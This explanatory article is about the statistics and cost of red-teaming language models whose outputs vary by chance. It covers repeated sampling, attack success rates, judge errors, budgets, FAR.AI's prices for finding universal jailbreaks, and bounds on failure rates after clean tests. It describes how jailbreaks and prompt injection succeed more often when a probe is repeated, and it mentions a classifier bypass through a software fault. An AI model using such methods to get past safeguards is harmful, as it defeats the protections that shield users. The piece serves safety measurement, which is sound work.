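# The cost of red-teaming AI models whose outputs vary by chance

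## Why one probe needs many samples

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. With a large language model, the attack is usually text. Testers make requests that the model should refuse, worded plainly or disguised, and see whether it complies. They may ask for help with a crime, for example, or for copyrighted text that the model has memorised. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), red teaming began as a way to collect examples of bad behaviour but increasingly produces figures, which people use to argue that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

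Measuring how often a language model fails is harder than finding an example of failure, because the model's output is partly random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software draws one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token. A tester can learn little from a single refusal, which could come from a model that refuses 60 percent of the time or from one that refuses 9,999 times in 10,000. The direct way to tell them apart is to repeat the prompt, and someone has to pay for and grade every repeat.

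### From a request to a verdict

Each data point comes from a short series of steps, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes formally. An attacker, who may be a person or a program, starts with a harmful request, such as a request for help with a fraud, and builds a probe from it. The probe is the prompt or scripted conversation sent to the model, and is sometimes the request word for word. The target model, with any filters around it, returns a response drawn at random. A judge, also a person or a program, grades the response 1 if it counts as a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and the response and its grade together make one sample.

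"Failure" here means a failure of the model, which is a success for the attacker. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A campaign is a whole run of probes in which the attacker adapts later probes to earlier results.

The chain yields two quantities that are easy to confuse. A probe's failure probability, written p, is the chance that a single sample from it is a failure. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful *requests* on which an attack succeeds. ASR@N allows N attempts per request and counts the request as a success for the attacker if any attempt succeeds. Plain "ASR" usually means ASR@1, but not always, and the number of attempts can affect the score more than anything else does. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method, Generation Exploitation, scored 89 percent and another, Greedy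 Coordinate Gradient, scored 31 percent on the same model. Those scores don't show which method is better, because Generation Exploitation had 392 responses per request in which to find a success and Greedy Coordinate Gradient had only one.

### Where chance enters

The most familiar source of this random variation is temperature, a setting that controls how the software draws tokens. At 0 it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities, and higher values make unlikely tokens more common. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that Ollama, a program for running open models, uses 0.8 unless the user changes it.

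Automated attacks also vary by chance. Many write their prompts with a language model or edit them at random, so two runs of the same attack on the same request send the target different probes. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four such attacks against open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five random seeds. In most set-ups, the attack success rate varied by at most 20 percentage points across seeds. In one it varied by 50 points, but that figure is based partly on a set of only ten prompts, where each changed result moved the rate by 10 points.

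A judge that is a language model running above temperature 0 can also grade the same response differently on two occasions. Monteuuis and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if ten gradings in a row came back "harmful". When they raised the judge's temperature from 0 to 1, the measured success rate of one attack fell from 86 to 32 percent. At temperature 0, the judge's verdicts never varied in their tests, though they could still be wrong. Judges vary in other kinds of evaluation too. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2 percent of prompt-level outcomes changed on an identical rerun. That judge was choosing the better of two answers, so the rate for safety grading may well differ.

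The last source of variation is the way shared servers group requests into batches, which can change a model's output even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gave a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, the order affects the last digits of the result, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same mechanism.

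Engineers can remove this effect. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers with rewritten routines, though in a separate speed test the better version of the fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. But an outside tester working through a company's interface can't install the fix. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models, ten times each at temperature 0, and found exact-match rates of 98.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So testers can't rely on a single sample even at temperature 0, and results at that temperature don't establish how the model behaves at the settings people use.

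### The arithmetic of asking again

Take a probe with failure probability p and draw n independent samples. Each one has a chance of 1 − p of not being a failure. Independence lets the tester multiply, so the chance that none of the n is a failure is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure has probability p in each independent sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is close to n × p while that product is small, so doubling the samples roughly doubles the chance. As n grows further, the chance levels off towards certainty.

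| Failure probability p | n = 1 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 63.4% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

A probe that fails once in 10,000 draws, as in the bottom row, will pass a 100-sample test 99 times out of 100, and even 10,000 samples will miss the failure more than a third of the time. How much such a clean result, meaning one with no observed failures, proves takes a separate calculation. A failure rate this low still matters to a company with many users. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which produces an average of one harmful output a day.

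The formula needs a single fixed p and independent draws. A campaign breaks both conditions, since later probes depend on earlier results. The formula also fails when p is an average over requests with different failure probabilities. Suppose half the requests in a test set have a failure probability of 0.02 and the other half can never fail. The average is 0.01, so going by the table, 63 percent of requests would fail at least once in 100 samples. The true figure is 43 percent, and more samples can never raise it above 50 percent.

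VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card (the developer's published test report) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The tests used prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a success rate above 79 percent by the eighth attempt. The measured rate was 78.6 percent by the two-hundredth attempt, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Most likely, the attack succeeded easily in some cases and hardly ever in others. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed in all 200 attempts.

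The spread of p across requests can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings, drawing 49 samples per request under each setting. The success rate on a single draw stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 draws climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others moved from practically zero to slightly above it, which made at least one success in 49 draws much more likely.

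Judges' mistakes accumulate by the same arithmetic. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, independently each time. With 50 tries per request, it would report a false success on 39.5 percent of requests even if the model never failed. They also ran an experiment in which the results depended heavily on the judge. They sent Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, 100 times each. A crude judge that only looked for refusal phrases found at least one success on all 50 requests. A language model following a written scoring guide found one on 50 percent, and an informal reading by hand found one on about 42 percent. Some of the responses the crude judge counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even the 42 percent figure is far higher than the result for single responses to the same unaltered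 requests, on which this model had scored zero with every automated judge.

### The same request 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and sent them unaltered to five open models whose developers had trained them to be safe. Each model gave one greedy answer per request, then 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, for a total of 3.13 million samples per model. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful output.

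| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the usual test, which samples one answer per request, four of these five models give almost no harmful answers. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gives at least one harmful answer to nearly three quarters of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the number of requests that get a harmful answer rises from one to about 56.

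The two columns differ in decoding as well as in the number of tries, so the whole jump isn't due to repetition. But the share of affected requests kept rising as samples accumulated at a fixed temperature, which decoding can't explain. Errors by the judge are a bigger worry. At 10,000 draws per request, a false-alarm rate of 1.3 in 10,000, spread evenly over requests, would produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percent with no real failures. On Olmo's answers, the same even spread of errors could not exceed about 2 in 100,000 without pushing its figure above 17.9 percent. That limit does not carry over to Llama, because judges can err more on one model's style of answer than on another's. The hand check by Nguyen and colleagues came out fairly close to their better automated judge, so the effect is very probably real, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

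The number of samples can also change how models rank. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled a few times, but to more requests when each was sampled 1,000 times. A buyer choosing between the two on a short test would have picked the one that does worse under repeated attempts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also found that models with similar scores on a shallow benchmark could differ more under repeated sampling. The ranking of attacks can change as well. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

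The five models in the 10,000-sample experiment were all small, none reasoned at length before answering, and every test was a single question and answer. The percentages are a poor guide to the leading commercial systems of late 2026, which are far more capable. The warning against relying on a few samples should still apply, since a handful can miss a rare failure in a large model as easily as in a small one.

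### Three questions, three budgets

How many samples are enough depends on what the tester wants to know, and red-teaming reports often leave that unsaid.

A tester who wants to know how often a given probe fails may need thousands of samples. If the probe fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in n samples is n × p, so it takes around 1/p samples to expect even one. Measuring p precisely takes far more, because the standard error of the estimate, relative to p, is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. To estimate a failure probability of 0.0001 to within about 10 percent, a tester needs about 100 failures and so about a million samples. Because sampling on this scale is expensive, Angell and colleagues built an importance sampler, which draws from a deliberately less safe model and corrects for the difference.

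A developer may care more about the model's average failure rate over a set of requests. Estimating this takes far fewer samples, provided the average isn't tiny, because the developer doesn't need to know p for any single request. For example, if the average failure rate is 5 percent, one sample each on 1,000 randomly chosen requests gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. But the average doesn't show how failures are distributed across requests. A rate of 1 percent could mean that every request fails once in a hundred tries, or that one request in a hundred fails every time, and these problems need different fixes.

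The remaining question is whether any working attack exists. A single reproducible success answers it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. The money goes into searching for probes, usually through campaigns, and a precise p doesn't matter until the search finds one that works. The search is often for a universal jailbreak, which works across most requests in a domain. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

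Repeated sampling still matters in such a search, because an attacker who tries each probe once will miss about 99 in 100 of the probes that work 1 percent of the time. Results for one wording are also a poor guide to results for another. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trickery, and the estimated failure probability often shifted by several orders of magnitude. They checked this on 100 of the requests by sampling 100 outputs per probe. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful output for 11 percent of the requests in their original wording and for 61 percent in their worst rephrasing.

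## The compute, labour and time that testing uses

The same equation turns each of these budgets into money. For one release of a model, testing costs

C = F + K × [b + n × (t + j)] + H.

F is the fixed cost of set-up, including the harmful requests, the grading rules and the software. K is the number of probes, and b is the cost of making each one. Each probe is sampled n times, and each sample costs t for the target model's response and j for the judge's verdict. H is the cost of paying people to check the judge's verdicts. When the developer ships a new release, the old results no longer describe the product, so the tester pays all these costs again, except for any part of F that can be reused.

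Some evaluations instead count the total arithmetic operations that the attacker, target and judge perform. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects that a single total doesn't show the separate limits on different resources, and that outsiders generally can't find out how much computation a closed model uses. A tester with plenty of computing power may still hit a cap on calls to the target. A total in dollars doesn't show such limits either, but testers know how much they paid.

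### One cent a sample

Suppose, as an illustration, that t and j together come to one cent. A tester wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure from a probe whose failure probability is 0.0001. The number of samples has to satisfy 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n ≥ 0.95, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

One probe would therefore cost about $300, and the 313 requests in the experiment by Angell and colleagues would cost about $94,000. With one sample per request, the total would be $3.13.

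The cost per probe is inversely proportional to the failure probability, so testing for a failure ten times rarer costs about $3,000 per probe. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent adds only about half to the cost. Testing 25 rephrasings of each request, each as many times as the original, would add about $2.3 million.

The 313 probes would need 9.4 million samples. For comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations in total, across 78 model reports.

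### What goes into the price of a sample

Judging often costs more than generating the response. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), an evaluation of conversational attacks, about $400 of some $600 in fees went on more than 72,000 calls to the judge, at about half a cent each. However, the judge graded answers from 12 models, while the other $200 covered only the seven commercial ones, so the comparison somewhat understates the cost of generating responses. In *AutoRISE* (2026), where an AI agent develops attack strategies, two runs cost $115.85. Judging accounted for 54 to 72 percent of the spending because three judges read every prompt and response.

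These figures suggest that a tester with a cheap target should look for savings in j before t. When the target is expensive, reducing t can save more. A model that reasons at length can be expensive because it produces many tokens before its visible answer, and the tester usually pays for all of them.

Agent tasks cost more to test because each sample is an episode in which the model reads files, calls tools and acts on the results, perhaps for dozens of steps. At each step, the model normally receives everything that came before. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,275,000 tokens of input over a 50-step episode, against 1,000 for a single step. Providers often charge less for text the model has already processed, which reduces the added cost but doesn't remove it. The judge may also have to read the whole record, because the harmful act can come at any step.

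BB Arena's *black-box cyber benchmark for AI models*, which sets agents to find security flaws in 100 practice systems, gives a rough low-end cost. Its best-value entry in November 2026 solved nine tasks and cost $1.24 per solved task. If that figure is the total bill divided by the solves, the whole benchmark cost about $11, or 11 cents per practice system, for a cheap model that failed most tasks. At a hypothetical price of $1 per episode, the 29,956 samples in the illustration would cost about $30,000 per probe, or $9.4 million for 313 probes. Few testers could pay that, so in practice agent tests use far fewer repeats.

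Some researchers set the budget first and measure what an attacker achieves within it. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of agents that assist with illicit tasks, caps the number of attack strategies and the number of turns per strategy, then records how much of the budget the attacker uses before the first jailbreak. This distinguishes an attack that succeeds on the second turn from one that succeeds on the last, which would count equally in a plain success rate.

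### Pricing a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has published unusually detailed prices. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested whether flagship models from four developers would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or cyber harm. They ran the tests in the weeks beginning June 29 and July 13.

Their attacks combined 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which allowed more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,500 of these "variants". Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500 by hand. A variant is a template that can carry any harmful request, so each variant gives one probe per request. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the requests in at least one of the five domains.

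A full run of all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 responses per model. The team instead tested in three stages, deciding separately for each variant, model and domain whether to continue to the next stage.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 |

The first stage needs 60,000 responses per model, a ninth of the full set, and rarely drops variants with high success rates. By the binomial formula, a variant with a true success rate of 75 percent has a 97 percent chance of passing, while one with a rate of 20 percent has about a 6 percent chance.

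The funnel is poor at finding attacks that depend on repetition, because each stage tests a variant on single responses. A variant that works one time in ten on every request would fail the first stage more than 99 percent of the time, yet an attacker who repeated it 22 times per request would succeed on about 90 percent of requests. FAR.AI's prices are therefore for attacks that usually work on the first attempt.

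**The dollar metric.** To put a price on each model's safeguards, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who draws variants at random from the pool, screens each one on eight samples, and confirms the survivors on a larger number. The attacker stops at the first variant to pass. With the symbols simplified, the expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × r.

The price per attempt, c, is calculated from the tokens used and the target's published prices. The term in square brackets is the average number of samples per variant. Every variant gets eight, and the share s that passes the screen gets another 95. V is the number of variants in the pool, and W is the sum of each variant's chance of passing both tests, so V / W is roughly how many variants the attacker tries before one passes.

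The last factor, r, corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful variants share no techniques and rises as they share more. For ten equally good variants, where each pair shares half of its combined techniques, r is 5.5, so the ten count as fewer than two distinct variants. This correction is debatable, because an attacker drawing at random from a fixed pool finds the first success equally soon whether or not the successes resemble one another. It makes more sense as an allowance for an attacker whose pool differs from FAR.AI's.

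As a hypothetical example of what the screen saves, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one variant in ten survives the screen, one in twenty passes both tests, and r is 1.5. The attacker then uses 17.5 samples per variant, goes through 20 variants and spends $52.50. Without the screen, the attacker uses 103 samples per variant and spends $309.

The figure of 103 samples comes from a standard sample-size calculation. The attacker wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a variant whose true success rate is only 75 percent, and an 80 percent chance of accepting one whose rate is 85 percent. The number of samples depends heavily on the ten-point gap between those rates. A five-point gap would require 441 samples, and a 20-point gap only 21.

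But the cost formula applies a looser pass mark than that calculation implies. To hold false acceptances to 5 percent, a variant would need about 85 successes out of 103, but the formula accepts 78. A variant with a true rate of exactly 75 percent would reach 78 more than a third of the time, even after the formula's downward adjustment for marginal variants. The 103-sample test is also one that the imagined attacker would run, whereas the last stage of the experiment used the 72 requests available per domain.

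The table gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, first with the eight-sample screen and then without it.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 / $719 | $307 / $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 / $838 | $393 / $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 / $925 | $316 / $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 / $954 | $581 / $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

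Screening cut the cost by a factor of between about 5 and 11. Using three screening samples instead of eight would have lowered the median cost across domains further, from $164 to $122 for Grok and from $393 to $285 for Gemini. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the result in every domain was "over $14,200", the statistical lower bound that the formula gives when the search finds nothing.

FAR.AI's headline prices for Grok and Gemini, $58 and $278, are lower than those in the table. They are plain averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The prices in the table are for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, pays to confirm that it is reliable, and gets reduced credit for near-duplicates. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence against conversational attacks, uses a similar average, dividing the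 average budget per request by the success rate. Such averages suit a comparison of defences, but they understate what a newcomer would pay for a first success when successes are few and alike.

The average cost per jailbreak can be lower for a single domain than for the whole model, because the overall count includes each jailbreak only once, however many domains it works in. If a tester spent $100 in each of five domains and found one jailbreak that worked in all of them, the average would be $100 for each domain and $500 overall. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok in cyber alone, against $206 in the table. The technical report doesn't support the announcement's description of the $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested, since a jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count and the search found none for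 Grok in biology.

The averages also suggest an upper limit on the cost of a response from a leading model. If $58 is the total divided by Grok's 63 jailbreaks, the random search cost about $3,700. It used at least 40,000 responses, so each cost 9 cents or less. The same calculation for Gemini gives a total of about $5,000 and at most 13 cents per response. Prices near those limits would raise the $94,000 in the earlier illustration to around a million dollars.

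FAR.AI's metric covers only part of the cost equation. It includes calls to the target but has no separate term for judging, and it assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The ranking of the models was stable when the team varied the settings, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend.

**Random search and expert steering.** The hand-built variants did far better.

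| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per variant tested, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search on Grok (77 against 6.3 percent) and about 26 times as often on Gemini (46 against 1.8 percent). The expert mostly found more of the same weaknesses. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so random search was enough to show where these models were weak. The dollar metric covers only the random search and leaves out the expert's time.

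FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can work better on the most robust models, but each needs its own search against the live target. They judged that running these searches across so many variants and requests would take too many resources.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release. In November 2026, however, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still showed the July results, while Gray Swan had posted reports on newer models such as Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

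### The judge's mistakes

FAR.AI also measured how often its judge was wrong, so the cost of the errors can be estimated. The judge combined three automated graders and counted a response as a jailbreak only if all three agreed. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. The judge flagged 2.3 percent of the responses they considered safe (false positives) and missed 23.6 percent of those they considered jailbreaks (false negatives).

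In the one-cent illustration, the false-positive rate gives about 690 false alarms and about three real failures per probe. Someone has to read them all to find the real failures. If each reading takes one minute and labour costs $30 an hour (both invented figures), the review costs about $345 per probe, more than the samples cost. Reviewing 313 probes takes about 3,600 hours.

Testers need more samples when the judge misses some failures. If the judge catches only 76.4 percent of failures, a failure probability of 0.0001 becomes a detection probability of 0.0000764, and a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure takes about 39,200 samples instead of 29,956. The cost per probe rises to $392 and the total to about $123,000. Extra samples make up for the misses only if the misses are random. They won't help if the judge always misses a particular style of harmful answer and the probe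 tends to produce that style.

These error rates may not hold for ordinary refusals, which make up nearly all the responses to a probe that fails once in 10,000 tries. FAR.AI labelled responses to jailbreak attempts, which are often evasive or half-compliant, and a flat refusal should be easier to grade. In random audits of two robust models, the judge wrongly flagged none of 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and two of 100 from GPT-5.5, but neither audit is large enough to rule out a rate of 2.3 percent. By contrast, the upper limit of about 2 in 100,000 for Angell and colleagues' judge on Olmo-3-7B's answers would mean less than one false alarm per probe. Review could therefore cost very little or more than sampling, and a tester has to measure the judge's errors on typical responses to find out which.

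For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI picked roughly as many responses that the judge had flagged as responses it had passed. In a normal run with few flags, the false-positive rate would probably be lower than the published one and the false-negative rate higher. Reviewers found 58 jailbreaks among the 206 responses from these two models that the judge had passed.

The judge's misses could have affected FAR.AI's results. If the judge misses 23.6 percent of successes at random, a variant that works on every request will score about 76 percent on average, barely over the 75 percent bar, and will fall short about a third of the time. In biology the judge missed 33 percent, so such a variant would reach the bar only about one time in twelve. That may partly explain why the search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The filters probably contributed too,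 since they blocked at least 80 percent of plain biology requests to both models before the model wrote anything.

Human graders also cost money and make mistakes. FAR.AI had a second person label a fifth of the responses, and agreement was good (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team then reread, blind, all 84 responses on which the judge and the human grader had disagreed, and changed the human label in 18 cases.

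### Hours, pay and bounties

Besides grading, people write requests, check that the requests are realistic, and look for attacks that software has missed. FAR.AI hired two outside firms so that two experts could rate each of 180 technical requests, a set-up cost that comes before any sampling.

Anthropic ran one of the largest published human red-teaming efforts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system in which separate models, called classifiers, screen the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to use one approach to get answers to ten dangerous questions, and their pay depended on how many the model answered.

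Sharma and colleagues put the effort at more than 3,000 hours, with a central estimate of 4,720 and a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The range is wide because they estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports. No participant got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to show a success, but the attack had relied on a fault in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

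At an invented wage of $50 an hour, 4,720 hours would cost $236,000, with an interval of about $162,000 to $371,000. A bounty can cost the developer much less, since it pays for results and most participants produce few. The participants still do the work, and they bear most of the risk of earning nothing. They may also stop early if they think they can't win, so hours under a bounty aren't equivalent to hours of salaried work by the same people.

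Logged activity can also come from people who aren't attacking the model. In a later round, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gave participants API access and asked them to report how long each jailbreak took to develop. It counted queries only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5 percent of the time, because others might have been using the API for ordinary work.

The time needed to find a jailbreak varies widely between models and subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. In one comparison, a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute eventually broke every system it tested. As safeguards improve, an amount of expert time that once produced dozens of jailbreaks may produce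 one or none.

### Time, and what parallel computing can shorten

Samples from a fixed probe don't depend on one another, so a tester can draw them all at once. If each takes ten seconds (an invented figure), 29,956 samples take 83 hours one after another and 50 minutes with 100 running in parallel. All 313 probes would take about three years in sequence, or 26 hours with 1,000 samples running in parallel. Running in parallel doesn't change the bill, but the provider has to allow that many simultaneous calls. Automated judging can also run in parallel.

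A campaign is harder to speed up, because the attacker needs the result of one attempt before designing the next. A tester can run many campaigns in parallel, but the steps within each campaign must still run in order, however much hardware is available. The two *AutoRISE* runs took about 15.4 hours. An agent episode has the same limit on a smaller scale, since step 20 can't begin before step 19 ends. Funnels and other early-stopping rules need fewer samples but allow a little less parallelism. For example, FAR.AI could run all its first-stage tests together, but had to grade them before starting the second stage.

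Adding people shortens human work only up to a point. Once ten reviewers have learned to grade consistently, they can work through a set of false alarms in about a tenth of the time one reviewer would need. Expert work can be harder to divide because much of an expert's time is spent learning how the particular model responds, so seven experts can't necessarily do in one hour what takes one expert seven hours.

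Time matters most around a release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, and FAR.AI began testing it the next week.

Access can also end without warning. The security company 0DIN was rerunning its known jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended the model (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). Eleven had worked by then, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Because the test stopped early, 11 is a minimum. FAR.AI, which counted only universal jailbreaks in its five domains, found none on Fable 5 in July.

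Rerunning old attacks is the cheapest way to test a new release, since the tester has already paid to create them. *AutoRISE* puts the cost at $1 to $3 for each additional model. But developers patch attacks that circulate widely, so a drop in the number that succeed may partly reflect fixes for those particular prompts. To find out whether a new attack would work, the tester has to pay for another search, with new probes and campaigns, and finish it before the next release replaces the model.

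## What a result with no failures proves

When a test ends without a failure, it's more useful to work out the highest failure rate at which that result would still have been reasonably likely than to report the observed rate with its usual margin of error. The observed rate is zero, and so is the margin, because the standard formula for it multiplies by the observed rate. Taken at face value, those figures would mean that the model never fails.

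### The rule of three

The chance of a clean result, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as p rises. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996. The bound is therefore close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

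| Samples, none a failure | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 2,100 | 0.1426% | 0.1429% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact formula to public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model with no failures on it could still plausibly fail on up to 0.57 percent of such requests, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test sets she reviewed has 2,100 items, which lowers the bound to 0.14 percent, or one in 701. At that rate, a model that received 10,000 comparable requests a day (an invented figure) would fail about 14 times a day.

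The rule comes from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the standard case for it in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (1983). *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, after keyhole operations.

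The 95 percent describes the method. If the true rate is above the bound, a test with no failures had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent.

FAR.AI's random search found no working variants in 1,000 attempts for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the share of the pool that works. If the software drew evenly from the 100 million or more combinations, some 300,000 variants could still work. But the result does show that an attacker drawing at random from this pool would probably need hundreds of attempts or more to find one.

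Readers can do this calculation only if the developer publishes the number of samples. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one measure for which a developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### Passing a bad model, and telling two models apart

A tester can compute a bound from a clean result on any number of samples, but a regulator may also want to name an unacceptable failure rate in advance and make sure that a model with that rate has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. Kaur calls a pass by such a model false certification. By the formula used earlier, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), this requires 299 samples for an unacceptable rate of 1 percent, 2,995 for 0.1 percent and 29,956 for 0.01 percent. Small public test sets are large enough only for the 1 percent rate. A model that fails 0.1 percent of the time has a 73 percent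 chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT's 313 requests and a 59 percent chance on AdvBench.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable models. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of a model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, tested against a limit of 1 percent. The model has only a 22 percent chance of producing 299 clean samples in a row. To pass 95 percent of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 0.017 percent, roughly 1/58 of the limit. A tester who wants to pass models only somewhat below the limit has to allow a few failures and draw more samples.

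Comparing two models takes more samples again. Suppose an old model fails 1 percent of the time and its developer believes the new one fails half as often. The standard formula for the number of samples per model is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.645 limits the chance of reporting an improvement that isn't there to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call the test's power. With rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, n is about 3,679 prompts per model. In Kaur's simulations, a test the size of AdvBench detected the halving 22.6 percent of the time, and the 2,100-item test detected it 59.3 percent of the time.

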